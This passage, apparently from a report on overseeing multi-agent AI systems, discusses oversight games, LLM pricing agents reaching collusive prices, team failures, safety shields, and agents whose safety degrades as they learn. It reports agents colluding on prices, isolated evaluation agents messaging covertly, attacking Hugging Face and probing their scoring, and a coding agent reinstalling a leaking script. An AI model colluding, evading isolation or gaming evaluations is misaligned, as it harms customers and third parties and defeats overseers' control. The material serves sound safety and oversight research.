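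Overman and Bayati also give conditions under which a large enough penalty makes every optimal pair of policies safe. They assume that any unsafe pair breaks the rules with at least some fixed probability $\eta$. This is a strong assumption, because a policy that chooses at random could break them only once in a million runs. Their proof also counts the full penalty for every violation, although the reward is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 50 a hundred steps ahead counts for only about 18, so the threshold they derive can be too low for late violations.

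Safety may cost some of the original task's reward. Suppose each correction by the human loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with letting the original agent carry on. The total loss is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10. It allows for a correction at every step, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But it doesn't cover a human who shuts the system down, unless stopping is nearly as good as carrying on.

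Another bound covers players whose rewards are not quite the same. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The private part changes a player's total value by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The comparison involves two players and two policies, so this error can enter four times. If the agent gains by playing, the human can therefore lose at most

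$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, that equals 4, or 80 times the largest private reward at any one step, so small differences in what the two players want can matter a good deal over a long task.

### A grid with lava

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route, then added lava in three places along the route it had learned. A simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random moves that avoided immediate danger.

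The violation rate fell from about 15% at the start of training to zero within 2,500 rounds. The share of steps in which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about half to 28.2% by the end, and the agent still reached the goal. The overseer therefore didn't have to be better than the agent at the task, but she had to recognise every danger, an ability the simulation gave her.

In a variant, each player had its own penalty: 0.05 for the agent when it asked and 0.5 for the human when overseeing. Violations again fell to zero. The agent asked in about 40% of steps while the human oversaw in only about 32%, so at least a fifth of the agent's questions came when the human wasn't checking. With individual penalties as high as 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem only limits the human's loss to 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so only the experiment supports the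 good result in this variant.

### Two language models and no human

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to let tonight's party guests in through a smart lock from eight o'clock, without saying when their access should end. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, turned each scenario into a short sequence of safe and risky steps and assigned each risky step a probability of going wrong.

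One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and another played the human, so the experiment didn't test a real overseer. Overman and Bayati trained the two copies separately on the shared reward in 114 scenarios, tested them on the other 30, and repeated the training ten times.

| | Agent asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
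| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

On average, the two players therefore failed to coordinate at no more than about 0.8% of risky steps. But the scenarios guaranteed a safe result whenever the agent asked and the human oversaw. The simulated human could fail to check the guest list, but she couldn't check it and still approve the wrong one, a mistake real reviewers often make.

The models also had help in recognising risk. Their instructions were to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky, and the description of the smart-lock step included the fact that the user had given no end time. When training began, they already asked and oversaw at about 85% of risky steps. Their behaviour changed more at safe steps, where both rates fell from 40–50% to below 10%. The experiment is good evidence that two models can learn to stop asking and overseeing when there is no need, but much weaker evidence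 that an agent would recognise a danger nobody had described to it.

### If the agent doesn't ask

Overman and Bayati give the human no way to override an agent that acts without asking, because they want to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The human's protection therefore depends on the agent choosing to ask. With an approval gate, by contrast, the software holds every covered action for human approval, whatever the agent has learned.

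The game can also settle into a pattern where nobody checks. With the penalty and costs from the first lava experiment, a single dangerous step gives both players these rewards:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is by far the best outcome. But asking only lowers the payoff if the human trusts, and overseeing only lowers it if the agent plays, so playing and trusting is also a Nash equilibrium. A proof that learning leads to some equilibrium doesn't exclude this one. The simulated players avoided it because they began by asking and overseeing about half the time. With these numbers, the agent gains by asking as long as the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, but it has no reason to ask a manager who has stopped looking altogether.

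Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how this can happen even when the agent knows about a danger. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator can't see this. A safe grasp is worth 430 points to her and a hazardous one costs her 840. She believes that 30% of such grasps are hazardous, so on average she expects to gain

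$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49,$$

and she trusts the robot. A question costs 100 points and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall into the aisle. The theorem about playing and asking offers no protection here, because playing leaves her no worse off than a question she would have ignored.

Tong's remedy is for both sides to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then know to stop the grasp whenever the robot asked. This would score 96 points more on average than never asking, even if the robot thought it only 50% likely that she minded such accidents. Tong also considers an operator who acts on a question only from the next round on. She may come to distrust the robot after seeing accidents, but if she knows it asks only about hazards, a single question is enough. The purchasing firm could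 adopt the rule from the start by having the buyer name the specific danger behind each question. If the buyer also asked about routine orders, its questions would soon stop being a sign of danger.

Zhu and Cai point out that if the buyer asks about an irreversible payment after making it, it is only notifying the manager. The firm could therefore make the order system hold such payments whether or not the buyer asks, and let the buyer use its own judgement about the rest.

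### Who decides what is unsafe

The safety result relies on someone listing the unsafe actions for every state. In the tool-use scenarios, a language model judged how serious each risk was, starting from notes by the benchmark's authors. In the purchasing firm, the list might include orders above €5,000 and payments to unknown accounts. If it omits orders from suppliers that use forced labour, the buyer will learn to play and the manager to trust on those orders, and the system will record no violations.

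In the off-switch game, the agent still needs a sensible range of possible human preferences to start from, even though learning what the human wants seems to avoid this problem. Carey shows how an error in that range can remove the incentive to obey, and therefore argues for designs that rest on weaker assumptions, such as one small module that developers have verified. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety rewards that rank above the task reward, so that no amount of task success can outweigh them. Obedience then depends less on the agent's uncertainty, but developers still have to define what the safety rewards measure.

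### Agents with different owners

The proof covers one agent and one human. Overman and Bayati conjecture that a potential game among many agents and people would be desirable, but leave the formal extension to future work.

The algebra would extend easily to a potential game with many players, because an agent that gains by playing still raises the potential, and each person's value still equals the potential plus a remainder. The ask-burden assumption would have to hold for every person and every agent. If the planner, buyer, checker and manager all received the same reward, they would satisfy both conditions.

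Agents with different owners may not be in a potential game. Suppose a supplier's sales agent raises its price on either Monday or Friday each week, and the firm's buyer orders on one of those days. The buyer wants to avoid the higher price, and the sales agent wants the buyer to pay it. If both choose Monday, the buyer gains by moving to Friday. The sales agent then gains by moving to Friday, the buyer by moving back to Monday, and the sales agent by moving back as well. Each move benefits the agent that makes it, so a potential would rise four times. But both agents end up where they started, where the potential must have its original value, so no potential can exist.

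Overman and Bayati respond to doubts about their conditions by presenting the conditions as specifications for designers, who can set the costs and penalties so that the guarantees apply. They don't assume that people and agents naturally form a potential game.

This is a reasonable answer for the part of the system that a designer controls. The developer of the purchasing agents can train all three on one reward that includes the manager's time. The developer can't set what the manager herself cares about, such as her bonus for full shelves, so any difference between her goals and the agents' reward has to go into $\kappa$, which somebody would have to estimate. For the supplier's sales agent, the developer controls neither the reward nor whether the agent asks.

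## Why control of each agent does not settle what the system does

Suppose the supplier also has a careful manager, who approves every price its sales agent quotes. With a competent person behind each agent, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Every agent has an overseer, and no agent acts without that overseer's approval.
2. Each overseer approves only acceptable actions.
3. Therefore, the system outcome is acceptable.

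The first two statements can both be true while the third is false, because whether an outcome is acceptable can depend on the combination of the agents' actions.

### Ten buyers and one budget

A larger firm runs ten buyer agents, each with its own manager and a weekly limit of €1,000. Their combined budget is €5,000 a week. One week, every buyer proposes a €900 order. Each manager checks that the goods are useful, the price is fair and the order is within the limit, and then approves it. The firm has spent €9,000, although no buyer broke its limit and no manager misjudged an order.

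Let $G_i$ be the set of actions that are acceptable for agent $i$ on its own, and let $C$ be the set of joint actions with an acceptable outcome. The overseers ensure that each agent's action lies in its own set $G_i$. The conclusion follows only if every combination of such actions lies in $C$:

$$G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n \subseteq C.$$

Ten translation agents working on unrelated documents would meet this condition, since ten good translations are a good result. The buyers don't meet it, because their limits allow total spending of €10,000. Lowering each limit to €500 would fix this, but in a week when only three buyers need anything, they could spend just €1,500 of the €5,000.

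One could reply that a competent manager would have considered the other buyers, and would have refused the sixth order if she had known that five of them had already spent €4,500. The argument then holds, but its second premise is much more demanding, because "acceptable" now means acceptable given what the other nine buyers are doing. A manager who sees only her own buyer can't judge that, however careful she is.

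### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing algorithms are the best-studied real-world candidate for this kind of failure, partly because economists can calculate what competition would have produced. In the usual model, sellers set prices at the same time in each round, and customers respond. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price is the one that would earn the sellers the most in total. Competition law generally targets agreements between sellers, so one seller's high price is usually legal on its own.

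Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result by the profit gain

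$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}},$$

which is 0 under competition and 100% under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost more than it gained. In this market, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. When both sellers were charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded to the cut by dropping to about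 1.54, and the seller that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. A manager reviewing either seller's price of 1.78 would therefore be right to approve it from her firm's point of view, even though customers, whom neither manager works for, pay more than the competitive price.

Economists dispute what causes these high prices. Some attribute them to programs that explored too little, others to the structure of the learning rule (reviewed in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). Calvano and colleagues have some evidence against a simple failure to learn, since their programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. A more serious problem is that the programs in a typical setting needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about 590 days at one price a minute, though prices began to rise much earlier.

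Other algorithms often compete as the textbook predicts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairs. The sellers offered identical goods, so the cheaper one took every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached the competitive range. Separate learning can therefore lead to high prices, but it does not always do so.

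### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to publish their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article of the same name. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed within four weeks: how often it changed prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to the weather. About 20% of stations met this test.

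Stations that adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, which they treated as a sign of support from headquarters. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and only at stations with local competitors.

The strongest evidence on how individual agents relate to the whole system comes from markets with two or three stations. Margins there rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (In an earlier version of the study, which covered only markets with two stations, the rise was 28%.) A trial of the software at one station in such a market would have shown no increase. When all the stations in a market had adopted it, they also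 became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This pattern fits the laboratory results but doesn't establish that the programs learned to collude. The researchers inferred software adoption from prices and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, it might have coordinated their prices directly. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

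### Language models set the prices

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment and told each to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and kept written notes, but could not communicate in any other way. Within 300 rounds, they reached prices above the competitive level.

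Small differences in the instructions affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each, both led to high prices, but the first led to substantially higher ones, with total profits close to a monopoly's. A manager could approve either version without noticing anything wrong. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

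Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars leads agents to set higher prices. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. This concern is part of what raises prices, but an overseer would seldom see it, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

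Reading each agent's reasoning more carefully may not be enough, because an honest account of why one seller chose its price doesn't show what effect that price has in combination with others. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' stated reasoning with their pricing. The model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

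### Do differences between agents restore competition?

Most of these experiments used copies of the same agent, while real competitors have different software, data and goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the main evidence that such differences protect customers. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, and a "patient" agent was told to maximise long-term profit.

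| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

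Differences in patience or data weakened the effect, and adding a fifth seller nearly removed it. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Four markets used a single company's model, six had two sellers from each of two companies, and one had a seller from each company. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds. In the single-company markets, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These percentages measure profit, so they aren't comparable with Keppo and colleagues' figures for price.

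Mixing the models didn't reduce the gain by itself. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each company had a significantly lower gain than the average uniform market. A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect in a mixed market.

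The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals and information, whereas Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and varied the model. Together, their results suggest that using models from different AI companies is a poor safeguard, and that different goals, unequal information and more sellers are better ones, at least in simulations.

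How a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that set a price every round using a full history that included rivals' prices kept prices high even when the goods were identical. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The researchers conclude that an auditor has to examine these deployment choices as well as the model and its instructions.

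All the results on language models come from simulations with simple demand, and nobody has measured the models' effect on prices in a real market. One counterexample is enough to refute the inference that a system is good because each of its parts is good, and the evidence provides that, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often the problem occurs.

### Errors between agents on the same team

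Agents that share a goal, unlike the competing sellers, can also fail as a team. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) studied seven frameworks for language-model teams on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. In one breakdown, about 42% were problems of specification and system design, such as unclear roles. About 37% arose between agents, for example because one didn't pass on information or two made conflicting assumptions. The remaining fifth or so involved checking the work and deciding when to stop.

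The people who labelled the failures agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that each category is the true cause. The percentages describe failures in the recorded runs, so they don't give the probability that a team fails.

Failures between agents are the most relevant here because an overseer watching a single agent may miss them, whereas an unclear role might be obvious from one agent's instructions. Suppose the planner asks for "40 screws, standard pack", meaning 40 packs. The buyer reads this as 40 screws and orders one pack. The checker confirms that the order matches the text and the budget. Each agent's interpretation is reasonable, but the workshop runs out of screws.

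Better models would prevent some of these errors, but Cemri and colleagues argued, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that they won't be enough, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly structured organisation. *Global Coherence* (2026) derives an exact mathematical condition under which a team goes wrong even though every agent is right. The predicted failures occurred in its experiments. Changing how the models reasoned didn't remove them, but making an agent responsible for the missing information did. In the purchasing team, one agent could keep the list of pack sizes and the others would have to use it.

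More recent work looks at larger and more varied collections of failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep some of their information private, as agents for a buyer and a supplier would. It relied mainly on AI agents to label the records and acknowledges that they may have missed some failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers categories for detecting trouble early, but explicitly presents them as a diagnostic tool and not a guarantee. It also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

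Adding another agent to check the work is a common response, but it helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad orders and their errors are independent, only 1% of bad orders get past both. If they run on the same model and have identical blind spots, 10% do. Zhu and Cai list such correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent designs. Using fewer agents is sometimes the better remedy. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews comparisons at equal cost and finds that simpler systems generally perform better.

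A team of agents can also be more effective than a single agent but less aligned. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports this for teams of language-model agents that were pursuing a business goal and that no one had designed to get around safety measures.

### The Hugging Face incident

In all these examples, the designers intended the agents to affect one another. But in July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In METR's assessment, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored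 them.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

This case differs from the budget example because breaking into another company's systems is unacceptable whichever agent does it. An overseer with a clear view of one participating agent might have had reason to stop it. The incident also shows that separation between agents is an assumption about the whole system. Divided evenly, 70,000 messages come to fewer than 60 per agent, so someone reviewing one agent's messages would have had little idea of the scale.

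### A shared cap and a shield

Some properties of the whole system can still have a firm guarantee, if software checks the joint action directly. For the ten buyers, the order system could keep one running total. Let $S$ be the money it has already committed this week and $B$ the budget. It accepts an order costing $x$ only if

$$S + x \le B,$$

and adds $x$ to $S$ in the same step. The total starts at zero and no accepted order can lift it above $B$, so spending stays within the budget whatever the buyers propose. If all ten propose €900, the system accepts five orders and leaves €500 unspent.

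The check and the update have to happen in a single step. Otherwise, two buyers could each see a total of €4,500, each place a €450 order, and bring spending to €5,400.

A cap works for quantities that add up. For other rules, a system may need to look ahead. Two warehouse carts that enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends haven't collided yet, but if they are going too fast to brake, nothing they do next will prevent it. A shield is software that blocks or replaces joint actions that could lead to such a situation. Let $W$ be the largest set of states in which nothing has broken the rule and at least one joint action is certain to keep the system inside $W$. In state $s$, the shield allows the joint actions

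$$\{a : s' \in W \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } P(s' \mid s, a) > 0\}.$$

If the system starts in $W$ and takes only allowed actions, it never leaves $W$, so it never breaks the rule. This guarantee holds whatever policies the agents follow, even if they retrain, store new notes or adjust to one another. The designer needs a complete list of what could happen after each joint action, but not the exact probabilities.

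In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues (2021) built shields of this kind for agents that learn together. A central shield monitors the joint action of all agents and corrects it when necessary. In their experiments, the agents stayed safe throughout training and their final policies were no worse. As with joint action learners, however, large teams have too many joint actions for this to scale well. The researchers therefore also tested using several shields, each covering part of the environment and whichever agents were in it, and this worked better for larger teams.

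Later work removed the need for a central check at every step. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one for each agent, so that the agents don't have to communicate while they run. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) derives a simpler obligation for each agent from a rule for the whole system, and proves that the obligations together imply the rule.

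Control of each agent settles what the system does if someone has also shown that the agents' individual limits together keep the system within its overall limit. For example, ten agents that can each spend at most €500 can't exceed a shared budget of €5,000. These fixed limits make the system less flexible, because one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

Each of these guarantees rests on assumptions that can fail for the ten buyers in ordinary ways.

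| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The model of the environment is correct | Suppliers add delivery charges after the order, and the cap never counts them |
| The rule is complete | The buyers stay within €5,000 and all order the same screws |
| The software controls every agent | Another department's buyer spends from the same budget with a company card |

A shield can also change behaviour in ways its rule doesn't cover. If orders go through as they arrive, buyers that learn from experience may start ordering on Monday morning, before the money runs out. The firm then stays within its budget but spends the money on office chairs and has too little left for the steel it needs on Thursday. Someone has to notice this and decide how to share the money.

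Pricing is much harder to shield. Enforcing a rule such as "no price above the competitive level" requires knowledge of costs and demand that no single seller has. The sellers also belong to different firms. A shield that controls only one seller has to allow for anything the others might do, so there may be no action that guarantees an acceptable market price.

### One overseer for the whole system

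If the problem is that each manager sees only a part of the system, one remedy is to appoint someone who sees all of it. This would work well for the ten buyers, because the firm owns all of them and the important fact is a single number. A purchasing director who kept a running total would notice the problem at the sixth order.

If the outcomes were more complicated, the director would reach the limit of what one person can supervise. In the pricing case, even complete records leave doubt about whether there was collusion. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes, since high prices may also reflect high costs or strong demand.

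Collecting the information can also create a risk of collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to price data weakened collusion, so a shared monitoring system that let sellers see one another's data could strengthen it. Clark and Ershov describe a related danger, in which a software provider helps competing clients coordinate by drawing on data from all of them. An overseer of the whole market would have to avoid sharing what she learns with the sellers.

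Oversight of the whole system can also be too slow. The pattern in petrol margins became visible only after researchers had compared many stations over a long time, while the stations reacted to price cuts immediately. A system-wide overseer who relied on such comparisons would be over the loop, able to change next month's rules but not to recover what customers have already paid. Clark and Ershov mention that regulators could act earlier by testing pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them. Lee's results suggest that such tests would need to include many combinations of competitors.

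Divided ownership is the hardest obstacle, because seeing the whole system doesn't give anyone the authority to change it. The purchasing firm can't halt the supplier's sales agent, and the supplier has good reasons not to share its agent's instructions. Technical standards don't solve this. Zhu and Cai conclude that Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks, makes the agents compatible but doesn't establish that they can safely delegate to one another. Shi and DiFranzo add that an agent working through a web browser can move from one organisation to another before the permissions that should govern it catch up. Of their 63 documents, 40 clearly showed the tools through which agents act, but only 4 clearly showed an independent check of the results.

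*Institutional AI* (2026) simulated pairs of language-model sellers that chose how much of two products to supply. Lee reports that telling the sellers not to collude didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that agents did respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so instructions may work for some models and markets. But they depend on each seller's cooperation, and each seller profits from high prices. The operator of an online marketplace could enforce rules for every seller on it, but it has no authority over sellers who move to another site, and it may itself earn more when prices are high.

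For most systems, it is therefore better to add a single overseer to the individual ones than to replace them. A manager who knows screws can recognise a poor order that looks normal in the totals, and the director can see when ten good orders together exceed what the firm can afford. When the agents belong to different firms, each firm can at least limit what the others' agents can do to it. The purchasing firm can't guarantee that its suppliers' agents compete, but it can have its order system reject any box of screws above €12, and that limit holds however the suppliers set their prices.

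## Changes after approval, and who answers for them

The €12 limit on a box of screws stays in force until someone at the firm edits it, but the agents it constrains keep changing. Suppose the firm tests its purchasing team for two weeks in January and approves it for use. By June, the developer has updated the model twice, the IT department has connected a new supplier portal, and the buyer has stored 300 notes. The approval still stands on paper, but the team is no longer the one the firm tested.

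A test shows how one version behaved in the situations the testers tried. It is evidence about a later version only if the changes don't affect the behaviour in question. A system of five agents with four versions each has $4^5$, or 1,024, possible combinations. At an hour per test, testing them all would take 128 eight-hour days, and a fifth version of just one agent would add another 256 combinations.

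The firm doesn't have to test every team, because it runs only one at a time. A well-chosen set of 16 teams is also enough to pair every version of each agent with every version of every other agent. But those 16 teams include only a quarter of the 640 possible groups of three versions, so they would miss most faults that occur only when three particular versions run together. This arithmetic holds only if someone knows which versions are running. A buyer that writes its own notes becomes a new, unnumbered version with each note.

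People also keep editing the instructions. A skill is a file of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the revision histories of 3,159 skills and found that 60% of the revised ones ended up longer.

A change can be unsafe even if its content was harmless at first. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, traces many failures to information that an agent reuses more widely, or with more authority, than its origin justified. For example, the manager might tell the buyer to skip the second quote because a machine has broken down. If the buyer stores this as "urgent orders need only one quote", the manager's exception becomes a rule, and the planner can trigger it by marking an order urgent.

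### Agents that became less safe by learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents changed their own memory, tools, weights or workflow. They call such a change "misevolution" when it leads to unintended harm.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent stored strategies from earlier tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
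| A search program rearranged the steps of a coding system | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents received records of past actions and the ratings they earned | Choices against the interests of users or others with a stake | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The researchers tried short instructions as remedies. For the two kinds of memory, they told the agent to treat what it remembered as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, they told the step that chose among answers to consider safety. Each instruction helped, but none restored the original behaviour.

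The researchers wrote the records in the last row by hand, so 71.8% measures how strongly a misleading memory affects agents, not how often they acquire one. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent acquired a misleading memory through its own interactions. It behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The measurement used only ten test questions at a time, but the logs recorded this sequence of events.

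Weights changed more gradually. In one experiment, a model wrote its own coding problems and trained on them, and its safety declined over 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it began training on its own problems. Testing every three months might reveal a slow decline like this, but a sudden one could go unnoticed for most of the three months.

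Shao and colleagues tested how agents create and reuse tools by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could create a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second one where security mattered. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. The agents were also poor at rejecting other people's malicious code. The best of six models refused 7.28% of 371 poisoned software projects, and 69.0% when instructed to check for danger.

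An agent can also become less safe without encountering harmful tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The models' weights did not change, but harmful requests succeeded more often after the experience in all 21 before-and-after comparisons. For GPT-4o on one set of web tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to 50%.

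In a second experiment, where the agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o reached 51% with its stored experience but only 38% when the researchers replaced that experience with instructions of the same length. The extra text in the prompt therefore wasn't the main cause. The stored experience mostly described how to complete a task, and rarely when to decline one, so a firm that checks only whether its agents have encountered bad examples would miss this problem. Letting agents also store refusals reduced the harm but made them refuse harmless requests.

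In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how harmful procedures that an agent learned in one task carried over to a later, innocent one. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. The same request is safe when the agent doesn't have the saved skill.

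The study tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method on 525 tasks. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session with only harmless tasks. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who judged updates by performance alone could easily have adopted the harmful ones. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, which is probably far more than most agents encounter. All the agents ran on the same model, so the study did not test whether the result holds for other models.

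Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that safety must decay in a group of agents that learns only from itself. They ran two small systems for 20 rounds. In the one that updated its weights, the average harmfulness of answers to hostile prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. But their mathematics shows only that an isolated group can't gain information about human safety standards from one round to the next, which is compatible with losing none. To derive a decline, they assume that behaviour missing from the training data tends to fade, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

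### Did anyone test human review?

None of these experiments tested human review as a remedy. Shao and colleagues tried instructions and retraining, and proposed but didn't test automated checks for new tools. Wang and colleagues suggested that people periodically review a sample of what the agents learn from, but didn't try it.

Mao and colleagues tested an automated remedy. A model examines each new skill and removes unsafe steps, and the system later favours skills with a good record. In tests on one agent, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. People only labelled results to check whether the automated judges were right.

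Human approval of changes exists in practice. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users in which experts must approve every change before it reaches users. With the experts' guidance, the part that diagnoses failed answers agreed with them in 123 of 150 cases, up from 108. This improvement in diagnosis doesn't show whether reviewers stop unsafe changes. No approved change to the system's knowledge had yet reached the live version.

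It is therefore unknown how many harmful changes a human reviewer would catch, but reading alone would probably catch few. The rearranged workflow in Shao and colleagues' study looked innocent because it only generated three answers and selected one. The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful. A reviewer would have had to run the new workflow on harmful requests to see this. Catch rates are low even for single actions, which gives no reason to expect better from someone skimming a list of changes.

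### Freezing, retesting and approving a range

The firm can respond to the lapse of approval by forbidding changes, testing each one, or deciding in advance which changes it will accept.

| Response | What it can guarantee | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | The firm runs the version it tested | Nothing changes by another route | The agents stop improving |
| Test after each change | No change takes effect before it passes | The tests reveal what matters | Time and money for every change |
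| Approve a range in advance | Every change stays within stated limits | All changes inside the limits are acceptable | Someone must foresee useful changes |

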